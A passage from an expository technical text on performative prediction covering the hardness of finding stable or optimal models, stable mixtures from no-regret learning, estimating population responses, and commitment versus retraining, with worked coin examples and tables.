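and plain retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever ρ is below 1. For the coin, β and γ are both 2 and L is 0.2, so ρ = 0.2. This is why each retrained value in the series 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 is five times closer to 0.25 than the one before.

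When ρ reaches 1, retraining can fail even on trivial problems. If the data consist of the single value z = −θ and the loss is (θ − z)²/2, retraining alternates between θ and −θ, although the stable model is 0. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. There is therefore probably no efficient method that always works.

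PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Its defining problem is like looking for a dead end in a city of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. You start at a junction with a street out and none in. You can never return to a junction you have visited, because it would need an extra street leading in. The city is finite, so you must eventually reach a dead end. But if the junctions are labelled with n binary digits, there may be 2ⁿ of them, and you may have to pass through most of them. A problem is in PPAD if it can be efficiently translated into a search for such a dead end, and it is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can also be efficiently translated into it. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

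The proof that stability is this hard uses a very simple learner. Let the loss be half the squared distance between θ and z, and let the population respond to θ with a single data point, z = g(θ). The best fit to one point is the point itself, so a stable model is a fixed point of g, where g(θ) = θ. Now take any hard fixed-point problem, given by a continuous map T, and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

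for some small λ. The fixed points of g are exactly those of T. In this construction ρ equals the largest factor by which g stretches distances. If T stretches them by at most 3 and λ is 0.01, then g stretches them by at most 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02. The price is precision, because g moves each point only a hundredth as far as T does. To find a point that T moves by no more than 0.1, one has to find a point that g moves by no more than 0.001.

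So the threshold lies near 1, and how near depends on the accuracy the learner demands. A model is δ-stable if, on the data it produces, no other model's loss is lower by more than δ. (The theorem uses a somewhat stricter condition on the slope of the loss.) For squared loss and a population that responds linearly, the problem is PPAD-hard even among cases where ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 when δ = 0.001.

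When ρ is at most 1, however, an algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy. The algorithm also works when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount of order δ⁴.

The correspondence between stable models and Nash equilibria makes this result less surprising but doesn't prove it, because the game between learner and population has only two players and might have been an easy special case. The reduction shows that it isn't, using a map T from Nash's existence proof. Any finite game has such a map, and its fixed points are the game's equilibria. A population that responds according to T can therefore encode a game among many other players.

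The same paper gives a lower bound that doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about PPAD. If the learner can study the population only by trying a model and seeing which model retraining would produce from it, the number of trials it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed, moderate accuracy.

These hardness results are worst-case and require many parameters or extreme precision. With one parameter and a continuous response, the learner can find a stable model by repeatedly halving an interval, however large ρ is. In ordinary strategic classification, the population's response has much more structure. The paper leaves the hardness of that problem open and suggests that it may be easier. It proves PPAD-hardness only for a version in which the decision-maker also sets the costs of changing features, for instance through audits and penalties, and both sides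 must choose from restricted lists.

### Finding an optimal classifier

The hardness results for optimal models in strategic classification are older. Hardt and colleagues prove that when the costs of moving are general, it is NP-hard for Jury to approximate its best possible accuracy. A fast algorithm for this would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The result holds even if Jury knows all the true labels, the distribution of cases and Contestant's costs, and even if the costs behave like ordinary distances. However, the theorem only covers approximation to within 1/|X|^η, where |X| is the number of possible cases and η is any positive constant. Since this tolerance shrinks as |X| grows, the theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, five percentage points of the best accuracy.

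The school that counts books escapes the problem because its costs are "separable", meaning that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

If staying put costs nothing, every family that wants to move moves to the accepted position with the lowest c₂, wherever it starts. Who gets in depends only on that lowest value, so Jury can try the possible values in turn. Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of k separable functions, with a running time exponential in k. Any cost function on a finite set of cases has this form for a large enough k, so k measures how far a problem is from the easy case of a single separable function.

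Jury might settle for a local optimum, a classifier that no change to a single label improves. One always exists, because there are finitely many classifiers and accuracy can't rise forever. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding one is PLS-hard. PLS is the class of problems in which one can check and improve a solution step by step, but reaching a local optimum may take exponentially many steps.

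The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network with weighted links into two groups so that moving any one node doesn't increase the total weight of the links between the groups. For each node, the proof creates a case that Jury should reject. For each link, it creates a case that Jury should accept but can't accept directly, because a heavier undeserving case would move to the same position. The link's case can still get in by moving to the position of either of its two nodes, if Jury accepts that node. Accepting a node therefore makes Jury right about the cases for all its links but wrong about the node's own case. Accepting both nodes of a link adds two errors, while the link's case still counts only once. With suitable weights, Jury's accuracy rises and falls with the total weight of the links between accepted and rejected nodes.

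Stable and optimal models are hard to find for different reasons. In well-behaved problems a stable model certainly exists, and it is easy to check whether a given model is stable; membership in PPAD requires both properties. There is no comparable test for whether a model is optimal.

### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo get around the hardness of stability by changing what the learner looks for. Instead of a single model, the learner uses a mixture, a probability distribution over models, and draws a model from it for each deployment or each person. People respond to the model drawn. In the school example, students react to the prediction they actually receive, and the odds behind it don't matter to them. A mixture is δ-stable if

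E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, θ′)] + δ for every model θ′

where E is the average over draws of θ. The left side is the mixture's own average loss. On the right is the loss of one fixed alternative, scored on the pooled data that the drawn models produce.

In the 2020 example, suppose the learner forecasts 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability. The outcome is 1 after a forecast of 0.49 and 0 after 0.51, so the loss is always 0.51² = 0.2601. The pooled data are half ones and half zeros, so the best fixed forecast for them is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore 0.0101-stable, since that is the gap between the two losses. Moving the two forecasts closer to 1/2 makes the gap as small as one likes, but it can't reach zero. Only θ = 1/2 has a loss as low as 0.25, and if the learner always forecasts 1/2, the outcome is always 0 and the best fixed forecast is 0.

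Farina and Perdomo use online learning to find such mixtures in general. An online algorithm picks a model in each round and then receives the loss. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round tends to zero. For convex losses, some deterministic algorithms guarantee this even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss, as a population does when it responds to a deployed model.

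Suppose the learner runs such an algorithm, deploying θₜ in round t and observing one case zₜ drawn from D(θₜ). By the definition of regret, the average loss on the observed cases exceeds that of any fixed θ′ by at most Regret/T. Because each zₜ is drawn from D(θₜ), the differences between observed and expected losses average out to zero. An average over rounds equals an average over a mixture that gives each of the T models equal weight, so this uniform mixture is stable up to Regret/T. The argument requires no assumptions about D, which may be discontinuous, and ρ may be arbitrarily large. The bound holds on average over repeated runs. For a single run, a version with an extra error term of order 1/√T holds with high probability.

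The rate then follows from known bounds on regret:

| Loss | Algorithm | Shortfall from stability after T deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | of order 1/√T |
| Strongly convex | Refitting to all past data | of order (log T)/T |
| Squared or log loss with d parameters | Online Newton step | of order d(log T)/T |

The method in the second row is like ordinary retraining, but the learner refits to the whole history instead of the latest batch. In the 2020 example, a learner who starts at 0 then forecasts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. After 100 deployments, the uniform mixture of these forecasts is about 0.025 short of stability. Ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and its mixture is 0.75 short.

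A hundred deployments may still be too many for an organization that releases a few dozen models a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/δ) and show that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. They start from a different zero-sum game, in which one player picks a mixture and a critic picks a fixed alternative θ′. The critic wins the amount by which θ′ beats the mixture. If the critic had to move first, the other player could copy θ′ and lose nothing. The minimax theorem implies that, for convex losses, the order of moves doesn't affect the value of this game, so some mixture must hold every critic's winnings to nearly zero.

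Convexity is essential here. Suppose the data match the model, z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so the learner's loss is lowest as far from the data as possible. Farina and Perdomo show that every mixture then falls short of stability by at least 1/4.

### What kind of equilibrium a stable mixture is

Farina and Perdomo call the result of no-regret learning a "(mixed) performatively stable equilibrium", which suggests a mixed Nash equilibrium. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, however, the players randomize independently, so the population's choice can't depend on the model drawn. A learner with a strictly convex loss would then never randomize, because the average of the models in a mixture always does better than the mixture against data that don't depend on the draw. In the mixed equilibrium of the 2020 example, only the population tosses a coin, and the learner always forecasts 1/2.

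Two weaker concepts allow the players' choices to be correlated. In both, a mediator draws a pair of choices from a known joint distribution and tells each player only its own part. In a correlated equilibrium (Aumann, 1974), no player gains by departing from the instruction after hearing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (Moulin and Vial, 1978), no player gains by committing to one fixed choice before hearing the instruction. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that players who keep their regret against fixed choices low end up in coarse correlated equilibria, which are easy to compute even in games whose Nash equilibria are not.

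A mixture is exactly stable if and only if pairing each drawn model θ with its data D(θ) gives a coarse correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. For the learner, the coarse condition requires that no fixed θ′ has a lower average loss on those data than the drawn models do, which is the definition of an exactly stable mixture. The population's condition always holds, because D(θ) is its best response to each θ.

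Stable mixtures are rarely correlated equilibria. In the 2020 example, a learner told to deploy 0.49 can infer that the outcome will be 1. If the outcome stayed fixed, switching to 1 would cut its loss from 0.2601 to zero. Because knowing θ reveals D(θ), the learner has no reason to switch only if every model in the mixture is stable on its own. A learner who pools all its data and refits one model will find nothing better than a stable mixture, but one who records which model was live for each case may well see that each model fits its own data badly.

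The literature on variational inequalities draws the same line. A variational inequality asks for a point from which no permitted move lowers the loss to first order, and for convex losses the stable models are the solutions of one. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, require this only on average over a distribution of points. They show that the relaxed problem is solvable in polynomial time if every alternative is a fixed point, but that it becomes PPAD-hard again if the alternative may depend on the point drawn in arbitrary ways. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, compare the relaxed solutions to coarse correlated equilibria and the original ones to Nash equilibria. (Strictly, they mean a version that adds up the players' gains from departing instead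 of checking each player separately.)

Stable mixtures don't contradict the hardness result, because finding one is an easier problem, and a stable mixture can predict poorly. In an example from Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments, the only data value is z = 2θ/3 and the loss is (θ − z)²/2. The only stable model is θ = 0, which predicts perfectly. But a mixture that picks θ = 0 with probability 1/4 and θ = 1 with probability 3/4 is also exactly stable, and its average loss is 1/24. A mixture can never have a lower risk than the optimal model, because its risk is an average of the risks of single models. Randomizing helps the leader in Conitzer and Korzhyk's game only because the follower responds to the probabilities.

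The mixture of 0 and 1 fails a slightly stronger test of stability, based on the slope of the loss. Farina and Perdomo introduce this test because it describes exactly the kind of mixture their algorithm finds. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the models in a mixture that passes the test gives a stable model, to the same accuracy. In the 2020 example, where D jumps and no finite ρ exists, averaging 0.49 and 0.51 gives 1/2, which is not stable. If averaging worked for every ρ well above 1, it would be a fast way to find stable models there, and therefore to find Nash equilibria of general games.

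## What foresight requires of the learner

A learner can reach a stable model by retraining, without knowing why the data changed or that its own deployments changed them. To act as a Stackelberg leader, it has to know how the population would respond to models it has not deployed. It needs this knowledge to compute one of the two terms in the gradient of the performative risk, while the other can be estimated from ordinary training data.

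### Learning and steering

A small change in θ alters PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) through both arguments at once, so the slope of the performative risk is the sum of two terms:

learning term = the slope of DPR(φ, θ) as θ varies and φ stays fixed

steering term = the slope of DPR(φ, θ) as φ varies and θ stays fixed

Both terms are evaluated at φ = θ. They correspond to the two ways to lower the loss, fitting the data better and steering the population. If the loss is smooth and the model is not at the edge of the permitted range, the learning term is zero at a stable model, and the two terms sum to zero at an optimal one.

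For the coin, DPR(φ, θ) = 1/4 − 2(0.2 + 0.2φ)θ + θ². The learning term is therefore 1.6θ − 0.4 and the steering term is −0.4θ.

| Model | θ | Learning term | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

At the stable model, raising θ from 0.25 to 0.26 would still lower the loss by about 0.001. At the optimal model, the two terms cancel.

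The learning and steering terms can sum to zero at a model that is not optimal. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct problems in which the stable model is the worst one available. In one version, θ lies between −1 and 1, the only data value is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The learning term is 0.25θ and the steering term is −0.75θ, so both are zero at θ = 0, the only stable model. But the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the learner converges to the worst model.

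Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2KL/γ of each other, where K is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In this problem the bound is 1.5, which is uninformative because no model is more than 1 away from zero. Miller and colleagues give a condition that rules out such cases. It requires ρ to be at most 1/2, which is half the threshold for retraining to converge, and it requires "mixture dominance", which means that any fixed model's loss on the data produced by the average of two models is no greater than its loss on a mixture of the data each produces separately. The performative risk is then convex, so any model where its slope is zero is optimal. For the coin, ρ equals ε, so the limit on ρ is essentially the earlier requirement that ε be below 1/2.

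### Conjectures about the response

Economists call a player's belief about how others will react to its choice a conjecture. The idea comes from the study of markets with two firms. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne, 2025) applies it to leaders who do not know the follower's best response. Such a leader makes the best choice it can given the response it expects.

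Suppose that the coin's learner expects only a fraction λ of the true response. It then counts only that fraction of the steering term, and it stops adjusting θ when

2(θ − q) − 2λεθ = 0

Since the actual bias is q = μ + εθ, the learner settles at

θ = μ/(1 − ε − λε)

Setting λ = 0 gives the stable model, and λ = 1 gives the optimal one. A learner who expects half the true response settles at 0.286, where the risk is 0.1847, which is about two thirds of the possible improvement over the stable model. Overestimating the response can be worse than ignoring it. At λ = 1.6 the learner settles at 0.417, where the risk is 0.1875, the same as for the stable model, and the risk is higher for any larger λ.

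Almost any model can be justified this way. A learner who expects the coin to respond in the opposite direction, with λ = −1, settles at 0.2, the model that ignores the response. Morri and colleagues note that for any outcome there are conjectures that make it an equilibrium. Economists therefore often require conjectures to be "consistent", meaning that near the equilibrium the expected response has the same slope as the true one. For the coin, λ must then be 1. Every Stackelberg equilibrium meets this requirement, but other outcomes may meet it too.

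A learner that has settled on a model gets no evidence about whether its λ is correct. The learner with λ = 1.6 expects a bias of 0.283 at its chosen θ and observes exactly that, and the learner with λ = 0 expects and observes 0.25. Either learner can test its conjecture only by changing its model.

### When foresight gains nothing

Sometimes the learner can do without a conjecture. Suppose that the model forecasts a single number θ, which the learner can choose freely, and that the outcome is z = m(θ) + noise. Deployment may shift the mean m(θ) in any way, but the noise always has the same variance σ². With squared loss,

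DPR(φ, θ) = σ² + (m(φ) − θ)²

A stable model forecasts the mean correctly, θ = m(θ), so its performative risk is σ². No model can have lower risk, so the stable model is also optimal. Conversely, if a stable model exists, every optimal model also has risk σ² and is therefore stable. With constant noise, every mean is equally easy to predict, so the learner has no reason to prefer one to another.

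All the conditions matter. In each row of the table below, one of them fails.

| Condition that fails | Outcome z | Forecast and loss | Stable θ | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | mean 1, standard deviation θ | θ, squared | 1 | 1/2 |
| Squared loss | mean 1 + 2θ, constant noise | loss is zθ | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| A model that can match the mean | x + θ + constant noise | θx, squared | 1 | 1/2 |

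The first and third rows are simple cases of examples by Miller and colleagues. In the first row, the learner accepts a biased forecast in exchange for less noise. The same is true of the coin, since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its mean. The second row follows an example in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), where the stable value is always twice the optimal one. In the third row, x is a feature with mean 0 and variance 1. Deployment adds θ to every outcome, but a forecast of the form θx has no constant term to absorb this. If the learner adds a constant term, the stable and optimal models coincide again.

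Even when the stable and optimal models coincide, knowing how the outcome depends on the model can help the learner find them. If the outcome has mean 2θ and constant noise, the only stable model is θ = 0, which is also optimal. But a learner who starts at 1 and repeatedly retrains moves to 2, then 4, then 8.

### What one deployment leaves open

The learner can estimate the learning term by averaging over data it already has. The steering term depends on data that do not yet exist. Suppose that the learner has deployed θ = 0.25 and tossed the coin so often that it knows the bias to be exactly 0.25. All three of the following coins would have produced the same data:

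| μ | ε | Steering term at θ = 0.25 | Optimal θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.214 |

The model is stable for each coin, and the learner can verify this. But whether the learner should raise θ, lower it or leave it unchanged depends on which coin it has, and it cannot find that out from more tosses at θ = 0.25.

Trying more models helps the learner find a nearly optimal one only if it also assumes something about the distribution map D. Farina and Perdomo need no such assumption to find a stable mixture. But if D can be anything, an untried model could have any loss, so no finite number of trials can show that the best model so far is nearly optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish two routes to optimality: general assumptions about the regularity of D, or an explicit mathematical model of it.

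### Trial deployments

In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan and colleagues assume only that similar models produce similar data. Their learner knows the loss function, so after deploying one model it can score every other model on the resulting data. It is uncertain only about how far the data would shift under a different model, and the assumption limits that shift.

Suppose the coin's learner knows that the bias changes by at most 0.2 per unit of θ, in either direction. It deploys θ = 0.25, observes a bias of 0.25 and incurs a loss of 0.1875. If it switched to θ = 0.5, the bias could rise to at most 0.3, so the loss would be at least 0.2, and the learner can reject that model without trying it. The same calculation excludes every θ below 0.179 or above 0.417. If the learner knew that the coin did not respond at all, it could identify the optimal model from this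 one deployment.

Jagadeesan and colleagues build an algorithm on such bounds and measure its regret, here relative to deploying an optimal model every time. After T deployments, the regret is at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · s^(d/(d+2))

up to logarithmic factors. Here s is the strength of the response multiplied by how fast the loss changes with the data, and d is an effective dimension, at most the number of parameters. When s is zero, only √T remains. Otherwise the number of trials grows quickly with the dimension. To halve the guaranteed shortfall of the final model, the learner needs 8 times as many deployments if d is 1, and about 4,000 times as many if d is 10.

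A learner can save trials by searching only near its current model. In *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, Du, Xie and Dong (2026) compute the learning term from current data and estimate the steering term by deploying slightly altered models, one for each parameter. The algorithm then proposes a step, deploys the result and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. If the two differ too much, it rejects the step and tries a shorter one. A model with 100 parameters requires 101 extra deployments per step, and the algorithm is guaranteed only to converge to a point where the slope is nearly zero. Du and colleagues also point out that trial models can affect the people exposed to them even when the algorithm rejects the step.

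### Estimating the response

Retraining already involves a series of deployments. A learner who has moved from θ = 0.2 to θ = 0.24 has seen the coin's bias change from 0.24 to 0.248. Dividing the change in bias by the change in θ gives ε = 0.008/0.04 = 0.2, and the learner can now calculate the optimal model.

Izzo and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, performative gradient descent. They assume the data follow a distribution of known form, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on θ in an unknown way. The algorithm uses past deployments to estimate how the mean changes with θ, computes the steering term from this estimate and the known loss, and moves against the full slope. It needs at least as many past deployments as there are parameters. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the approach to more kinds of distributions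 and losses.

Small differences are hard to measure, however. To estimate ε with a standard error of 0.02, the learner would need about 600,000 tosses at each of θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.24, but only 3,700 at each of θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. The models at 0 and 0.5 have risks of 0.25 and 0.2, well above the stable model's, so the learner would need about 70,000 further tosses near the optimum to make up for the extra loss during the experiment. The stable model may therefore be the better choice for a forecaster with few cases left to predict.

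Miller and colleagues propose deliberate experiments of this kind for problems in which deployment shifts the data in proportion to θ. The learner first deploys randomly chosen models, estimates the shift by linear regression, and deploys θ = 0 to observe the unshifted data. It then simulates the data that each candidate model would produce and picks the candidate with the lowest simulated loss. The method needs on the order of d/Δ samples to come within Δ of the optimal risk, where d is the number of parameters. General methods that observe only the risk of each deployed model need on the order of d²/Δ². In the simulated credit market, a few thousand samples were enough, while a general method had not fully converged after a million.

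These estimates assume that the population responds at once. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) adapt their algorithm to populations that respond gradually. If the coin's bias moves only halfway to its new value each period, a learner who starts from a settled bias and measures after one period will estimate ε as 0.1. This estimate corresponds to the conjecture λ = 1/2 and leads to θ = 0.286.

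Historical records can replace experiments only if the learner can use them to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe treating the forecast as one more feature when predicting the outcome. This can fail if past forecasts were a continuous, deterministic function of the other features, because the two then always vary together. If the coin's records all come from a single model, the forecast is always 1/2 + θX, so X could account for the whole effect. Some randomness in past forecasts solves the problem. Since each toss responds to its own forecast, the learner could vary θ at random from toss to toss and estimate μ and ε together. This would not work for loan applicants who respond to the bank's rule as a whole.

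### The cost of a wrong response model

Any such estimate relies on a simplified description of the population. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, ask how much a learner loses by optimizing against the wrong one. They prove that

excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The excess risk is the difference between the learned model's performative risk and the optimal model's. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models θ, between the true performative risk and the risk according to the best-fitting response model. The statistical error comes from fitting that response model to limited data.

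The proof takes three steps. First, the chosen model's true risk exceeds its estimated risk by at most the combined error. Second, its estimated risk is no higher than the optimal model's, because the learner chose the model with the lowest estimated risk. Third, the optimal model's estimated risk exceeds its true risk by at most the combined error.

Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin of their own. The learner forecasts a chance of heads θ between 0 and 1, and the true chance is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ². The learner wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. If it spreads its trials evenly over the range, its estimate of β approaches μ + 0.75η. With μ = 0.05 and η = 0.3, β is 0.275, and the three candidate models compare as follows:

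| Model | Forecast θ | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Optimal for the assumed line | 0.806 | 0.200 |
| Truly optimal | 1 | 0.150 |

Even with the wrong response model, the learner achieves almost a third of the possible gain over the stable model. The excess risk is 0.05, below the theorem's upper bound of 0.15.

More data would not close the remaining gap, because it reduces the statistical error but not the misspecification error. For a broad class of problems, the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how to compute confidence intervals for solutions of this kind. These intervals are for the optimum under the assumed response, so for this coin they would narrow around 0.806 and eventually exclude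 the true optimum.

A wrong response model can also do harm. Du and colleagues simulated responses to models trained on credit and income data. When everyone responded according to the same linear rule, the methods of Miller and colleagues and of Izzo and colleagues did better than their own. When Du and colleagues split the population into two groups that responded in opposite directions, the trust-region method did best. The methods that rely on a response model stalled or got worse, and the two-stage method finished where the performative risk was steeper than at its starting point.

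### Causal knowledge instead of trials

Sometimes the learner can tell in advance which responses will matter. Credit scores in the United States have traditionally counted accounts on which the applicant is an authorized user, who is not liable for the charges. For a fee, some companies add applicants to a stranger's well-maintained account, which raises their score but does not change how reliably they repay. FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude authorized-user accounts. After warnings that this might violate a rule protecting spouses who share accounts, it gave these accounts less weight instead.

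*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies a learner that knows the causes and effects of the outcome and which features people can change, but not necessarily what people want. The learner can safely use the causes of the outcome because, although people may change them, the way the outcome depends on them stays the same. It can also use effects of the outcome that nobody can manipulate, even indirectly, along with the other causes of those effects. Together, these features form the outcome's "stable blanket", a term unrelated to performative stability.

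Kühne and colleagues prove that the best forecast from the stable blanket is at least as good as the best forecast from the causes alone, whatever changes people make. But this comparison holds the changes fixed, and people may respond differently to the two forecasts. The result still holds in the game if people want to maximize the learner's loss, or if they want a high (or low) prediction and their costs do not depend on the model. If they have other aims, the forecast from the causes alone can be better.

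If the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the best forecast from the causes has a squared loss equal to the variance of the noise, however people respond. As in the constant-noise case above, this forecast is therefore both stable and optimal among models that use only the causes.

Models that use other features may still do better. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss with two effects. People can manipulate the first. The second copies the outcome, with a 10 percent error rate when the first effect equals 1. People can therefore influence the second indirectly, so the stable blanket is empty and the learner forecasts 1/2, for a squared loss of 0.25. A forecast based on the second effect has a loss of at most 0.09 whatever people do.

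Causal knowledge can be wrong too. Kühne and colleagues tested their approach on a tunnel with a light source and several sensors, two of which the follower could interfere with. A causal diagram based on published information about the device suggested using only the settings of the light. Statistical tests contradicted the diagram, possibly because background light affected all the sensors. Another method looked for features that had the same relationship to the outcome in three training environments. It also selected two sensors that the follower could not interfere with, and its forecast had a lower error than the one based on the diagram. This learner made no trial deployments, but it needed data from environments that already differed.

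## Commitment and the temptation to retrain

A learner who has found the optimal model also has to keep it in place. Let θ* be an optimal model and θˢ a stable one. Then

PR(θ*) ≤ PR(θˢ)

because θ* has the lowest performative risk of all models, and θˢ is one of them. This is the leader's advantage over simultaneous play. (In some games the leader would do even better by moving second.) For the coin, the advantage is 0.1875 − 0.1833, or about 0.0042. Elsewhere it can be zero or enormous. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*, study a contest in which two rivals divide fixed budgets among several prizes. At one ratio of budgets the leader gains nothing by moving first, and in extreme cases its relative gain has no upper limit.

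The drawback of this advantage is that the optimal model usually doesn't fit the data it induces. Refitting the coin's optimal model to that data gives θ = 0.267, which would lower the loss if the population didn't change. But the population responds to the new model, so the bias drops to 0.253 and the loss rises from 0.1833 to 0.1860.

| Model deployed | Bias it produces | Actual loss | Loss expected after refitting |
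|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3333 | 0.2667 | 0.1833 | 0.1789 |
| 0.2667 | 0.2533 | 0.1860 | 0.1858 |
| 0.2533 | 0.2507 | 0.1872 | 0.1872 |
| 0.25 (limit) | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Each refit appears to improve on the current model when judged on the current data, if only in the fifth decimal place, but it raises the loss once the data respond to the new model. The first refit alone loses 64 percent of the leader's advantage. The learner may not notice the increase, because individual losses vary so much. It would need about 75,000 tosses under each of the first two models for the difference in average loss to reach twice its standard error.

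### Policies that their makers want to abandon

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem in public policy, using the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are built, the best policy will be to protect them, so they build, and army engineers then build the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone use it freely, but if the government always allowed this, there would be fewer inventions.

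Their formal version has two periods. People make a decision x₁ in the first period, and it depends on the policy π₂ that they expect in the second. The two ways of choosing π₂ lead to different conditions:

chosen in the second period: effect of π₂ with x₁ fixed = 0

chosen in advance: effect of π₂ with x₁ fixed + effect of π₂ through x₁ = 0

Kydland and Prescott call the first policy "consistent" because the government never wants to depart from it. In prediction, the effect with x₁ fixed corresponds to the learning term, and the effect through x₁ corresponds to the steering term. A consistent policy therefore corresponds to a stable model, and the best plan made in advance corresponds to an optimal one. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which Kydland and Prescott shared, calls this a problem of time consistency.

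Kydland and Prescott describe retraining by governments. A government estimates a model of the economy and chooses the best policy for it. The new policy changes people's behavior, so the government has to estimate the model again and revise the policy. In most of Kydland and Prescott's examples, this procedure converged to a policy that was consistent but not optimal, though it sometimes failed to converge and made the economy less stable.

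In their view, the cause is that people have already acted on what they expected the decision to be, so the problem can arise even if the policymaker weighs every future consequence correctly. In the coin example, suppose the population has to settle the bias before the learner deploys anything, so that q = 0.2 + 0.2θᵉ, where θᵉ is the model people expect. The learner announces 0.333. If people believe this, the bias is 0.267, and the learner does best to deploy 0.267 instead. People who see this coming expect 0.267, which produces a bias of 0.253 and tempts the learner to deploy 0.253. Repeating this reasoning gives the same sequence of numbers as retraining, which converges to 0.25. Unless the learner can bind itself, its only credible announcement is the stable model.

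The result is different if people merely react to the past. Kydland and Prescott concede that ordinary planning methods would work if expectations depended mechanically on earlier prices. Suppose that the coin's bias depends on the previous model, q = 0.2 + 0.2 × (previous θ), and that the learner counts next period's loss at a fraction δ of this period's. Raising θ slightly changes the current loss at the rate 2(θ − q). It also changes the next period's loss at the rate −0.4θ, because it raises the next bias. When θ has settled down, the learner's condition is

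2(θ − q) − 0.4δθ = 0

which gives

θ = 0.2/(0.8 − 0.2δ)

With δ = 0 this is the stable model, and as δ approaches 1 it approaches the optimal one. At δ = 0.9 the learner settles at 0.323, where the risk is 0.1834, almost the minimum. A patient learner who knows how the population responds therefore needs no promise to keep the optimal model, because it can foresee the outcome in the second row of the table. Impatience has the same effect here as underestimating the response, since δ replaces the fraction λ in the earlier formula for a learner with a mistaken conjecture.

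Commitment matters most when people have to act before they see the model, such as when students choose courses years before they apply to a university. It also matters if the person who decides whether to retrain cares mainly about fitting the latest data.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

The coin's learner commits to a forecast that is more extreme than the data warrant. In other problems, the learner should commit to a more cautious one. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer, such as a search engine, that wants to match an allocation y to an agent's natural action η, for example a website's real relevance. The designer sees only the action x and uses a linear rule, y = βx + β₀. Agents differ in their gaming ability γ and respond to the rule with

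x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy x is to manipulate. The more weight β the designer gives to x, the more x reflects gaming ability instead of relevance.

In their illustration, a naive designer who starts with β = 1 and repeatedly re-estimates it reaches a fixed point at β = 0.7. The designer would do better to commit to about 0.6. But once it does, agents manipulate less, the data become more informative, and re-estimating β by regression would give about 0.75.

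We can check these numbers in the simplest case, where gaming ability is unrelated to relevance. We scale relevance to have a variance of 1 and write k for m² times the variance of γ. With β₀ set to remove any average error, the expected squared error is (1 − β)² + kβ⁴. A fixed point at β = 0.7 requires k to be about 0.87. The error is 0.30 at that point and 0.273 at β = 0.6, so commitment reduces it by 0.027. Refitting the regression at 0.6 gives β = 0.76, and if agents didn't react, switching to that value would cut the error to 0.239, a further reduction of 0.034. The temptation to retrain is therefore larger than the gain from commitment, as it is for the coin.

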